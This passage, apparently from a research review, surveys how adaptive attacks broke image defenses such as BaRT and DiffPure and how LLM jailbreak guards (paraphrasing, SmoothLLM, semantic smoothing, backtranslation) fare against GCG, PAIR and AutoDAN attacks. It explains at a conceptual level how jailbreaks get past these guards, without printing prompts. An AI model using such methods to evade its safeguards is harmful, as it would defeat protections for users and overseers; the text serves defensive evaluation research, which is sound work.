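BaRT's designers had not justified their choice of transformations, so a better choice might have resisted attack. Sitawarin and colleagues assembled 33 transformations with usable gradients and used an automatic search to tune them for robustness. The tuned defense kept 70.79% accuracy on Imagenette under a plain EOT attack, but 6.34% under an attack they designed themselves.

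The difference came from three changes. First, the new attack combines the classifier's predictions across transformed copies before computing a loss, which is the best wrong class's score minus the right class's score. This matches the defense, which averages predictions across copies and then picks a class, whereas plain EOT computes a loss on each copy and averages the losses. Second, the attack gives more weight to gradients that pass through the classifier's shortcut connections. Third, it carries momentum over from earlier steps. The first two changes make gradients from different random draws agree more closely, and momentum speeds up progress when they disagree. Momentum alone reduced accuracy to 23%, and the other two changes without it reduced accuracy to 51%.

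Sitawarin and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that researchers treat as a standard benchmark. Even when AutoAttack was combined with EOT, the defended classifier kept 85.46% accuracy, barely below the 89.04% it had without any attack. Anyone who had run only this benchmark would have reported a nearly unbreakable defense. AutoAttack usually stops working on a picture once it has fooled the classifier, which makes sense if the defense always gives the same answer, but against a random defense that one success may have been luck.

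Four months after the re-evaluation, *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) still described BaRT as one of the few defenses to survive attacks tailored to it.

### Why the adaptive tests fell short

Almost no defenses came with an adaptive test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether these tests had become good enough. They selected thirteen defenses, each illustrating a different idea, from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them. Most of the defenses added no robustness, since their accuracy under attack fell to that of a baseline model. The attacks needed no new techniques, and all were simpler than those the defenses' designers had tried.

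One common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defense without rethinking it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues did not examine BaRT, but its original test made this mistake. The test was adaptive in design, but its result depended on its weakest component, the slope estimates. BPDA and EOT were a reasonable starting point because they had beaten Guo and colleagues' five transformations. But in 2018, BPDA with a slope of 1 was enough for a single cleaning step that barely changed the picture. BaRT chains many steps, some of which change the picture a lot, so the attack needed good slopes for each one. In the rebuilt version, 21 of the 26 transformations have true slopes that the attacker could have used directly.

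Another mistake was leaving the cleaning step out of the attack. Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the whole defense wherever possible, especially its preprocessing functions. This advice applies to several of the thirteen defenses, including Mixup Inference, which blends the input with other pictures before classifying it, and ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture. It was the only one of their six recurring lessons that applied to Mixup Inference.

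Some tests also used a loss that did not measure whether the attack succeeded, so even a perfect search for its maximum might not have produced an adversarial example. Suppose an attacker tries to make an image cleaner's output as different as possible from the original picture. The best solution might be a picture with very different colors that the classifier still labels correctly.

Several designers had claimed that adding adversarial training made their defense stronger. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because a classifier trained on a weak attack does not learn to resist a strong one. Sitawarin and colleagues saw the same with random transformations. On CIFAR-10, their tuned defense kept 29.91% accuracy under attack, or 41.30% with adversarial training added, while Madry and colleagues' adversarial training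 alone kept 45.30%.

### Randomness and accuracy pull against each other

Better attacks broke particular random defenses, but Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that the approach itself has a deeper problem.

Gao and colleagues first found that most earlier defenses had too little randomness to make much difference. The EOT attack on random resizing and padding had used 1,000 steps with 30 random draws each, or 30,000 gradient computations. Gao and colleagues matched its 100% success rate with 200 steps and one draw per step. A new random choice is made at each step of an iterative attack, so the attack averages over these choices even if it wasn't designed to. Against Guo and colleagues' transformations, an attack using 1,000 gradient computations succeeded 99.0% of the time.

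Increasing the randomness to strengthen the defense also makes a classifier less accurate if it wasn't trained on heavily transformed pictures. Developers usually fix this by training it on such pictures until the transformations no longer affect its answers. But a classifier that is completely unaffected by them gives the same answer with and without the defense, so an attack works just as well in both cases.

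Gao and colleagues prove this in a simplified setting where each input is a single number. Inputs of class +1 are normally distributed around 1, inputs of class −1 around −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier looks only at the sign. The defense adds a random number θ with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, and the attacker may shift the input by at most ε. Robust accuracy here means the share of initially correct answers that survive the attack. For the undefended classifier it is

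Φ(1 − ε) / Φ(1)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. With ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, their formulas give the following:

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Correct answers that survive | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Defense added, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Classifier retrained on defended inputs | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
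| Retrained, with a majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The defense raises the survival rate from 82.2% to 85.7%. It moves class +1 far from the decision boundary, where the attacker can do little, and moves class −1 onto the boundary, where half the answers are wrong before any attack. Retraining removes some of the gain in survival. A majority vote over many random draws removes the rest, because the random numbers cancel out and the classifier again classifies by the sign of the input.

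The last column counts all inputs. On that count, the two defended classifiers without a majority vote get fewer right under attack than the undefended classifier, and the defended classifier with a majority vote only matches it. The apparent robustness came from leaving hard cases out of the count, which fits Gao and colleagues' conclusion that the protection results from errors the defense introduces.

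Their theorem depends on the assumptions of this setting, but experiments with real pictures support the same conclusion. They applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to Imagenette photographs. Retraining brought accuracy on clean pictures back above 90%, but attack success also rose to nearly 100%. They acknowledge that random cleaning can still hinder an attacker who has few queries or doesn't know the transformations.

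A purifier that always returned a natural-looking picture might avoid the trade-off, because the classifier would need no retraining. Gao and colleagues placed diffusion purification in the same family as the defenses they criticized, but said understanding its robustness would take substantial further effort.

### DiffPure: add noise, then remove it

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into pictures by removing the noise a little at a time. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used one to build a defense called DiffPure. It is the image defense most similar to a language model that paraphrases prompts. In both, a general-purpose generator trained on ordinary data, without any attacks, regenerates the whole input, and its output differs from run to run.

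DiffPure first mixes the attacked picture *xₐ* with noise:

*x*(*t*\*) = √α · *xₐ* + √(1 − α) · *z*

Here *z* is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen noise level *t*\* rises. If α is 0.9 and color values run from −1 to 1, the picture keeps 95% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. An attacker's change of 8 levels out of 255 is at most 0.06, about a fifth of the noise's standard deviation.

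DiffPure then removes the noise in many small steps. At each step of length *h*, it updates the picture *x̂* as follows:

*x̂* ← *x̂* + ½β(*x̂* + 2*s*(*x̂*, *t*))*h* + √(β*h*) · *z′*

β controls the amount of noise for this step, and *z′* is a little fresh noise. The important term, *s*, is the diffusion model's estimate of the direction in which the picture becomes more probable. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure starts from *t*\* = 0.1 and takes 100 steps of 0.001. An ordinary classifier then labels the resulting image.

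Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise never increases the statistical distance between the distributions of clean and attacked pictures. Enough noise would erase any attack, but it would also erase the picture's subject, so *t*\* has to be a compromise. The paper also bounds how far the purified picture can be from the clean one. That bound is the full size of the attacker's change plus two terms that grow with *t*\*. Because it is never smaller than the attacker's change, it doesn't prove that purification removes the attack, and the evidence for removal had to come from tests.

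Testing was difficult because computing an exact gradient through 100 steps requires storing the intermediate results of every step, which takes more memory than a graphics processor usually has. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which calculates the gradient by solving a second equation backwards in time and needs only a constant amount of memory. This let them run AutoAttack against the complete system. DiffPure beat the best adversarially trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 by up to 5.44 percentage points.

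### The same benchmark, tested again

Several teams later repeated this test on CIFAR-10 with the same classifier, WideResNet-28-10, and changes of up to 8 levels. Lee and Kim did so in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) and Kang and colleagues in *DiffAttack* (2023), followed by Liu and colleagues and then by Kassis, Hengartner and Yu in *DiffBreak* (2024). *DiffBreak* also includes the earlier teams' figures. DiffPure's accuracy without an attack is 89 to 90% in all of these tests.

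| Test | How the attacker got the gradient | How the test scored each picture | DiffPure's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | One purification | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Exact, through a shorter purifier | One purification | 48.28% |
| Kang and colleagues | Adjoint method, with extra losses at each step | One purification | 46.88% |
| Liu and colleagues | Full gradient | One purification | 62.11% |
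| Liu and colleagues | Full gradient | 20 purifications, any error counts | 56.25% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected full gradient | One purification | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected full gradient | 20 purifications, any error counts | 30.86% |

The attacks differ in type and number of steps, and Kassis and colleagues used only 256 pictures, so gaps of a point or two are not meaningful. The 22-point drop between the first two rows is far too large to be due to chance, and it is four times DiffPure's largest lead over adversarial training.

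Lee and Kim's correction replaced the adjoint method's approximate gradient with an exact one from a stand-in purifier. The stand-in takes fewer, longer steps, for example 10 instead of 100, so the attacker can differentiate through all of them exactly. The attacker then tests the finished picture on the real purifier. Although the stand-in differs slightly from the real purifier, its gradient guided the attack much better than the adjoint method's approximation.

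Liu and colleagues used checkpointing, which in principle gives the exact gradient of the real purifier. The program saves the picture after each step and, on the way back, recomputes the steps one at a time. This should have produced the strongest attack, yet it left 62.11% accuracy. Kassis and colleagues blame faults in the implementations and found several:

- **Mismatched times.** A widely used software library rounds the times of the denoising steps slightly differently from an attacker's own code. The recomputed steps then don't quite match the originals. Over 100 steps, the error in the gradient can grow as large as the gradient itself.
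- **Too few random draws.** Earlier tests usually averaged 10 to 20 draws per attack step. The averaged gradient kept getting steadier up to about 64 draws.
- **Missing paths.** Some purifiers consult the original picture again during denoising, to keep the content intact. The attacker's change therefore affects the result by a second route, which earlier gradients ignored.

The corrected attack reached 48.05% in 10 steps, while others had used up to 100. It also averaged 128 random draws per step, so the correction may not explain the whole difference.

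The missing paths mattered most for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. An attacker can therefore influence the result only through the path that earlier code ignored. MimicDiffusion's accuracy under attack was originally reported as 92.67%. With that path restored, Kassis and colleagues measured 2.73% when any error in 128 purifications counted as a failure, and 25.78% when a majority vote decided.

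BPDA would not have exposed any of this because it assumes that cleaning barely changes the picture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that diffusion purifiers make substantial structured changes even to clean pictures. On a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16, with a majority vote over ten purifications, DiffPure's accuracy was 72.27% under BPDA and 39.45% under an attack using the corrected gradient.

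### One lucky run

The other correction in the table concerns scoring. DiffPure makes new random choices each time it runs, but most tests purified each attacked picture once and recorded whether the classifier got it right. If a picture fools the classifier in 10% of purifications, a single test would usually count it as harmless, but an attacker who can submit it 20 times has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once.

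*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) raised this problem of resubmission and counted a picture as broken if any of several purifications failed. *Stochastic Security* (2020) had made the opposite complaint about an earlier purifier: if a defense classifies by averaging many runs, an attack that succeeds on only one run has not beaten it. Both papers are right about the systems they describe. The scoring has to match how the classifier will decide and how often the attacker can try.

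Kassis and colleagues recommend that defenders take a majority vote over repeated purifications of each picture. With the larger classifier and 128 purifications per picture, DiffPure kept 47.72% accuracy under their attack using this vote, compared with 17.58% when any single error counted as a failure. Purifying one small picture 128 times took about 27 seconds on a high-end graphics processor.

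They then beat the majority vote by requiring the altered picture to stay perceptually similar to the original, as judged by a neural network, instead of capping the change to each color value. This let the attacker make larger but smoother changes that spread across neighboring pixels, which DiffPure's noise does not easily mask. Accuracy fell to 2.73% with WideResNet-28-10 and to zero with three ImageNet classifiers. These results don't belong in the table above because the attack has a different limit, but a real attacker has no reason to respect a cap on each color value. *TARO* (2026) repeated the attack on a DiffPure variant and also measured 0.0% accuracy. The new purifier it introduces was substantially more robust.

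### Where the protection came from

Kassis and colleagues argue that an attacker can make DiffPure's denoiser produce a picture that the classifier gets wrong, although DiffPure's designers expected denoising to pull attacked pictures back to natural ones. The denoiser is itself a neural network, so an attacker who controls its input can use an accurate gradient through it to steer its output. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) had already observed this problem in an earlier kind of cleaning network, whose output under attack contained more unwanted noise than its input.

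Other experiments suggest that most of DiffPure's remaining strength comes from its randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested purifiers against an attacker who knows the random choices in advance, and concluded that purifiers mainly evade effective attacks by chance and cannot remove adversarial changes. *Shared Vulnerabilities* found that purifiers rarely restore the original picture and more often smooth or redirect the attacker's changes. Diffusion purification is therefore closer to BaRT than its design suggests.

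Thorough tests still take a lot of computing time. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports an attack that ran for two days on two high-end processors, even though the purifier had been weakened to only nine denoising steps. Of 64 pictures that were classified correctly at the start, 14.1% withstood the attack by the strictest measure. An earlier attempt with a trained imitator had used about 2,000 processor hours. Designers of new purifiers therefore tend to reuse tests that need less computing. *NADD* (2026), for example, follows Lee and Kim's 2023 procedure with 20 random draws per step.

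*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) is an example of better practice. It tests purifiers for the page images that AI agents read, using an attack with exact gradients through every denoising step. The researchers also checked whether the attack had run long enough. On 20 pages from web shops, running it longer lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 2.5 percentage points and a second one's by another 15, so the shorter attack had overstated the second purifier's robustness. They also raised the permitted change to 128 levels, enough to turn any page a uniform gray. By the rule that Athalye and colleagues proposed, an attack without limits should always succeed, but the purifiers still kept 30% and 35% accuracy on ten pages. Some of that accuracy may come from the agent guessing, but the attack may also still miss some weaknesses.

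### Randomized smoothing: a guarantee within a fixed distance

Every defense so far rests on attacks having failed, so a better attack can overturn it. Randomized smoothing rests on a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier *f* and define a new one, *g*. To classify a picture, *g* adds random noise to it many times and returns the class that *f* gives most often:

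*g*(*x*) = the class *c* that maximizes P(*f*(*x* + *z*) = *c*)

The noise *z* is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Suppose *f* returns class *A* on noisy copies with a probability of at least *p_A*, and every other class with a probability of at most *p_B*. As long as *p_A* is larger than *p_B*, *g* returns *A* for every picture within a distance of

*R* = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p_A*) − Φ⁻¹(*p_B*))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The distance is the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes to all color values. If nothing is known about the other classes except that they share the remaining probability, *p_B* is 1 − *p_A* and the formula shortens to *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p_A*).

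The proof limits how much damage a shift of the picture can do. When the attacker moves the picture by a distance *d*, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if *d* is small compared with σ. In the worst case, the probability of class *A* falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p_A*) − *d*/σ). If σ = 0.5 and *p_A* = 0.9, a shift of 0.5 lowers the probability to at worst 61%, so *A* still wins the vote. The probability can't drop to one half until the shift reaches 0.64. The proof doesn't depend on how *f* works or how the attacker searches, so it still holds if the attacker finds a better gradient.

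With this method, Cohen and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier that is both correct and certified to a distance of 0.5 on 49% of pictures. The method needs a classifier that copes well with noise, and ordinary ones don't, so developers normally have to retrain them on noisy pictures. Denoised smoothing avoids this by placing a denoiser *D* in front of an existing classifier. The proof works for any *f*, so it also covers the combination *f*(*D*(*x* + *z*)). The denoiser can be a diffusion model, which makes the system look much like DiffPure, but a smoothed classifier takes a vote over many noisy copies and is certified only up to the distance *R*.

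That distance is small. A 224-by-224 color photograph has 150,528 color values, so a total distance of 0.5 allows each value to change by only a third of one level. Changing every value by 8 levels, which people can barely see, gives a distance of about 12, or 24 times the certified distance. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also notes that certified distances are typically smaller than imperceptible changes. Beyond the certified distance, smoothing is a random defense without a guarantee. With σ = 0.5 and changes of up to 8 levels per value, Gao and colleagues' attack made a smoothed ImageNet classifier give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker in 40.3% of cases.

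More noise would increase *R* for a given *p_A*, but it makes pictures harder to recognize, which lowers *p_A*. Certificates based on Gaussian noise cover only L2 distance, as *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains, though other kinds of noise can certify regions of other shapes. Nobody can calculate *p_A* exactly for a large network, so the developer estimates it from samples, and the certificate holds only with high probability. According to Kassis and colleagues, certifying a diffusion purifier takes thousands of samples per picture.

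A certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) looks for attacked pictures that a smoothed classifier gets wrong, and rates each one by the distance within which the certificate guarantees the same wrong answer. The guarantee also requires a way to measure the attacker's change, so later versions for prompts had to replace Gaussian noise with changes to characters or words.

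## Paraphrasing and perturbing prompts, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023 Zou and colleagues published greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that appends about 20 nonsense tokens to a harmful request. It uses the gradients of a freely downloadable model to choose tokens that stop that model from refusing. The resulting strings could also work on commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT, and software could produce them in any quantity.

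These suffixes resembled the noise in an attacked picture because they carried the attack but had no obvious meaning. Rewording the prompt would probably remove them. Two months later, Jain and colleagues tested this idea, which they took explicitly from image defenses such as MagNet and Defense-GAN. They knew that informed attackers had overcome those defenses, and wanted to find out whether the same would happen with text.

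### The first paraphraser

The researchers optimized GCG suffixes for 500 steps on two small chatbots, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, and also tried them on a third, Alpaca-7B. ChatGPT paraphrased each attacked prompt in at most 100 tokens, following a one-line instruction. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of refusals, such as "I'm sorry".

| Target model | Attack success without paraphrasing | Attack success with paraphrasing | Same requests with no suffix |
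|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's benefit to the attacker. It could do little for Alpaca, which had very little safety training and answered 95% of the harmful requests even without a suffix. A paraphraser of this kind preserves the meaning of a request, so it relies on the target model's safety training to refuse harmful ones.

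The small drop from 95% to 88% has a different cause. ChatGPT sometimes detected a harmful request and returned an apology instead of a paraphrase, which then became Alpaca's prompt. Jain and colleagues saw this as a possible second benefit, since an attack would also have to get past the paraphraser's safety training.

All the suffixes in the table came from attacks on undefended models, so the results apply to an attacker who does not know about the paraphraser.

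Paraphrasing also made ordinary answers worse. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, performance fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Some of this loss seems avoidable, because ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues expected a larger loss on prompts that teach the model a task through examples.

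### Splitting the tokens differently

Retokenization is a milder defense that keeps the wording and changes only how it is split into tokens. For example, "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". GCG chooses particular tokens, so a different split could disrupt the attack. Models can usually handle odd splits in ordinary text because their training data contains many misspellings.

A tokenizer builds its tokens by merging smaller pieces, and Jain and colleagues skipped a random share of the merges. Skipping 40% worked best, reducing attack success from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but on a third model, Falcon, the rate rose from 70% to 78%. Vicuna also answered more harmful requests that had no attack suffix, up from 6% to 11%. The researchers suspected that safety training on normally split text does not carry over fully to broken tokens. Vicuna's win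 rate on AlpacaEval fell from 54.4% to 47.6%.

They also tried an adaptive attack, using suffixes of single characters separated by spaces, which leave little for the tokenizer to split. With retokenization, these suffixes succeeded 11% of the time on Vicuna, no better than no suffix, and 50% on Guanaco, about the same as the original attack. But the researchers had optimized the suffixes without retokenization. An attack that averaged over many random splits, as EOT does for random image transformations, might have done better.

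### An attack on the paraphraser itself

Jain and colleagues proposed a two-stage attack on paraphrasing. The attacker first finds a suffix that works on the target model, then searches for an input that makes the paraphraser output that suffix.

They tested the second stage by using GCG on a small paraphraser whose parameters they had. The model is identified as LLaMA-2-7B-chat in the main text but as Vicuna-7B in the appendix. When told to paraphrase a long string of nonsense, it returned exactly the ten-token string they had chosen. An attacker with a paraphraser's parameters can therefore steer its output, much as Kassis and colleagues later steered DiffPure's denoiser.

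This was a single example, though, and Jain and colleagues did not report a success rate over many requests or whether the target model then complied. The attacker also needed the paraphraser's parameters, which nobody outside OpenAI has for ChatGPT, the paraphraser in the main experiment. The researchers thought the attack would be harder if those parameters were hidden, but left the question open. The long nonsense input would probably also have triggered the filter for improbable text that they tested in the same paper.

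### Why text might favor the defender

Preprocessing had worked better in these tests than it had for images, and Jain and colleagues gave several reasons why this might last.

Optimizing text is hard. An attacker can change a pixel slightly along the gradient, but can only swap a token for a different token, so the gradient is a rough guide and the attack has to try many candidates. In one experiment, researchers used GCG to search for suffixes that both broke the model and looked probable enough to pass the filter. As they gave the second goal more weight, attack success soon fell below the rate for harmful requests with no suffix. For images, they would have expected an optimizer to achieve both goals quickly.

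They also estimated that the attack takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. Their budget for GCG was 513,000 model evaluations. A longer suffix does not necessarily help the attacker, because there are more combinations to search with the same budget.

Finally, commercial developers keep their models' parameters secret. Jain and colleagues cited Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID as working systems that owe much of their security to such secrecy.

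They said their conclusion would reverse if someone developed much better optimizers for text, which would make the security of language models look more like that of image classifiers again. Stronger text optimizers arrived in 2025 and 2026.

The argument had already weakened by then, because it mostly concerned attacks that search token by token. In October 2023 Chao and colleagues released PAIR, which uses a second language model as the attacker. This model writes a jailbreak in ordinary language, often as a story or role-play, then reads the target's answer and revises the prompt. PAIR needs no gradients, and by default it runs 20 parallel conversations of three rounds each, for a maximum of 60 prompts. Jain and colleagues had anticipated something like this, writing that a truly adaptive attacker would probably switch to a different kind of change, but their estimate of the compute an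 attack would need did not account for it.

They also wrote that nobody had yet broken DiffPure, an image defense, perhaps only because attacking it took so much computation. But DiffPure lost much of its protection when it was tested with better gradients.

### SmoothLLM: random typos and a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted randomized smoothing to prompts. Their guard works in four steps:

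1. It makes *N* copies of the prompt and randomly changes a share *q* of the characters in each one.
2. The target model answers every copy.
3. A judge, which may be a list of phrases or another language model, marks each answer as a jailbreak or not.
4. The guard takes a majority vote and returns a random answer from the winning side.

The edits can replace scattered characters ("swap"), replace a continuous run of characters ("patch") or insert new ones. Because GCG suffixes depend on exact tokens, a few typos usually break them. Without a defense, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of those to Llama 2. With swaps and more than six copies of the prompt, both figures fell below 1%. Even two copies with 10% of characters swapped reduced them to 13.9% and 3.1%.

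SmoothLLM was less effective against fluent attacks such as PAIR, since a language model can still follow a story with typos in it. PAIR's success rate fell from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4.

SmoothLLM also adds misspellings to ordinary users' prompts. In *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), a different team from SRD-GUARD's, had GPT-4 rate answers to benign prompts from 1 to 10. SmoothLLM lowered the average from 8.71 to 7.35 for GPT-3.5 and from 7.36 to 5.81 for Llama 2. Paraphrasing lowered it by only about 0.3 points for GPT-3.5 and about 0.1 for Llama 2.

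For their adaptive test, Robey and colleagues proved that SmoothLLM is not differentiable and concluded that GCG cannot attack it directly. They could not average the gradients over edited copies because character edits change the number of tokens, which gave the gradients different sizes. They then built a stand-in that randomly edits tokens instead of characters, ran GCG on it, and tried the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM. These did no better than ordinary GCG suffixes.

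This was a serious attempt, and it resembles the combination of BPDA and EOT that broke the image cleaners. But Athalye and colleagues had described a missing gradient as a warning sign in 2018, and the failure of one stand-in shows little about other attacks, such as PAIR, which doesn't need a gradient.

### What SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes

SmoothLLM comes with a formula for the probability that it stops an attack. The formula assumes that the attack is *k*-unstable, meaning that it fails whenever at least *k* characters of its suffix change and works otherwise. If α is the probability that random edits change at least *k* suffix characters in one copy, the guard succeeds with probability

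P = Σ C(*N*, *t*) · α*ᵗ* · (1 − α)*ᴺ⁻ᵗ*, summed over *t* from *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*

C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. The formula gives the chance that the edits break the attack in at least half of the copies. A typical attacked prompt in the paper has 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. Swapping 10% means choosing 16 positions at random. If eight changes to the suffix are enough to break the attack, α, the chance that the edits break it in a single copy, is about 0.8, and using ten copies raises the chance of stopping it to about 99%.

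The vote can also lower the chance of stopping an attack when too few edited copies break it. If only 30% of copies do, a vote among ten has a 15% chance of stopping the attack, half that of a single copy.

The guarantee is therefore very different from Cohen and colleagues' guarantee for images, which holds for every attack within a certain distance. SmoothLLM's formula assumes the attack is fragile and calculates how well the vote exploits that fragility, so an attacker can escape the guarantee by finding a prompt that still works with typos.

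Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the assumption rarely holds even for the attacks it was designed for. As they changed more characters in GCG and PAIR attacks, the success rate fell gradually instead of dropping to zero. One curve they fitted to GCG on Llama 2 predicts 9.7% success after ten changes and levels off at about 4%. They propose a weaker, more realistic assumption, under which an attack may still succeed with probability up to ε after *k* changes, and derive a new bound from it. But the developer has to estimate ε from existing attacks, so the bound doesn't cover an attacker who optimizes for resistance to edits.

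The original assumption makes little sense for fluent jailbreaks, which have no separate suffix to damage. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) audited SmoothLLM and five other defenses on six open-weight models, using 100 publicly circulating jailbreaks written in ordinary language. Nobody had adapted these prompts to the defenses. In one of its case studies, random character edits raised attack success.

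Other attacks also got past SmoothLLM. *CCJA* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM struggles with coherent jailbreaks, including those from AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. In *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues filled the prompt with a few examples, chosen by random search, of a model complying with harmful requests. Their success rates were above 80%, and mostly above 95%, on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models protected by SmoothLLM or a filter for improbable text, or both.

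### Semantic smoothing: paraphrases and a vote

Several members of the SmoothLLM team helped develop a successor that changes the wording instead of the characters. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, kept the copies and the vote but had a language model rewrite each of ten copies. The model can correct the spelling, change the verb tense, substitute synonyms, translate, summarize, paraphrase or reformat the prompt.

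In the best version, a small neural network chooses the rewrites for each prompt. Ji and colleagues trained it on GCG and PAIR attacks and on benign instructions, rewarding refusals of the attacks and correct answers to the rest. The network learned to favor summaries and reformatting for attacks, and spelling or tense changes for benign prompts. Legitimate users therefore receive mostly light edits, which addresses the main weakness of SmoothLLM. With this defense, Vicuna satisfied 44.2% of the formatting and content requirements in a set of benign instructions, compared with 46.8% without a defense and 18.7% with SmoothLLM's swaps.

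Against attacks prepared on an undefended Vicuna, semantic smoothing reduced success from 100% to 2% for GCG, 20% for PAIR and 26% for AutoDAN.

The defense assumes that a rewrite preserves the meaning of a legitimate prompt but removes whatever makes an attack work. Ji and colleagues themselves found evidence against the second assumption. When they had Vicuna paraphrase 100 prompts with GCG suffixes, the suffix disappeared in 17 cases. In the other 83, Vicuna turned the nonsense into a recognizable jailbreak strategy, such as asking for the answer as a poem or as computer code. In a separate experiment, people saw an answer to an attacked prompt and two paraphrases, and they picked the one that came from that prompt 74% of the time. The paraphrase apparently captured some of how the model had interpreted the suffix.

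A paraphraser can thus preserve an attack in different words instead of removing it. The reworded attacks were usually weaker, since paraphrasing alone still reduced GCG's success on Vicuna to 12%. But paraphrasing had looked promising because the suffixes were thought to be meaningless noise, and the finding undermines that idea.

Ji and colleagues ran PAIR and AutoDAN directly against the defended system. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded 34% of the time and AutoDAN 42%, compared with 76% and 90% without a defense. The defense still halved attack success, but the earlier test had suggested a reduction of about three quarters or more. A single paraphrase in the style of Jain and colleagues did much worse, leaving PAIR at 70% and AutoDAN at 60%. Summarizing every copy did nearly as well as the trained network, holding PAIR to 38% and AutoDAN to 46%, but it degraded performance on benign prompts much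 more.

They did not test an adaptive version of GCG. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) later reported that a newer attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded 38% of the time against GPT-3.5 defended by the trained version of semantic smoothing.

### Backtranslation: guessing the prompt from the answer

Wang, Bai and colleagues built a defense that reconstructs the prompt from the model's answer, because an attacker writes the prompt but controls the answer only indirectly. The target model first answers the original prompt. If it refuses, the guard returns a standard refusal. Otherwise, a second language model reads only the answer and guesses what the user asked, choosing the most harmful possibility if there are several. The target model then answers the guessed prompt. If it refuses, the guard refuses the original prompt too. Otherwise, the user gets the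 first answer.

Suppose an attacker hides a request for a theft plan inside a long role-play, and the target model writes the plan. A second model is given only the plan and tries to infer the prompt behind it. The result is a short, direct request for help with stealing, which the target model is likely to refuse.

This defense uses the rewritten prompt only to check an answer the target model has already given to the attacker's wording, so it is not strictly a rewriting guard. Legitimate users therefore get normal answers unless the guard refuses by mistake. The average quality rating fell only from 8.71 to 8.60 for GPT-3.5, though from 6.80 to 6.34 for Vicuna-13B. Generating a second answer raised the average response time on benign prompts from about 42 to 87 seconds on the researchers' hardware. Stopping that answer after 20 tokens, which is enough to recognize a refusal, reduced the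 time to 50 seconds.

Backtranslation depends on a target model that refuses harmful requests when they are stated plainly, so it would not have helped Alpaca. It also depends on correctly guessing the prompt from the model's answer. To avoid refusing benign prompts because of bad guesses, the guard calculates how probable the original answer is given the guessed prompt. If the probability is too low, it skips the check and returns the original answer. An attacker could try to exploit this by getting the model to answer in a form that the second model cannot interpret. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks using ciphers may defeat the current version.

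### PAIR against the complete system

The same paper contains one of the clearest early comparisons between attackers who know about a guard and attackers who don't. Wang and colleagues ran PAIR against each undefended model and tried the resulting prompts on the defended versions. They then ran PAIR directly against each defended system. The table gives attack success, which is 100% minus the paper's defense success rate.

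| Target model | Attacker | No defense | SmoothLLM | Paraphrasing | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Unaware of the guard | 64% | 30% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 | Attacks the defended system | 64% | 72% | 36% | 24% |
| Llama-2-13B | Unaware of the guard | 36% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Llama-2-13B | Attacks the defended system | 36% | 18% | 46% | 6% |
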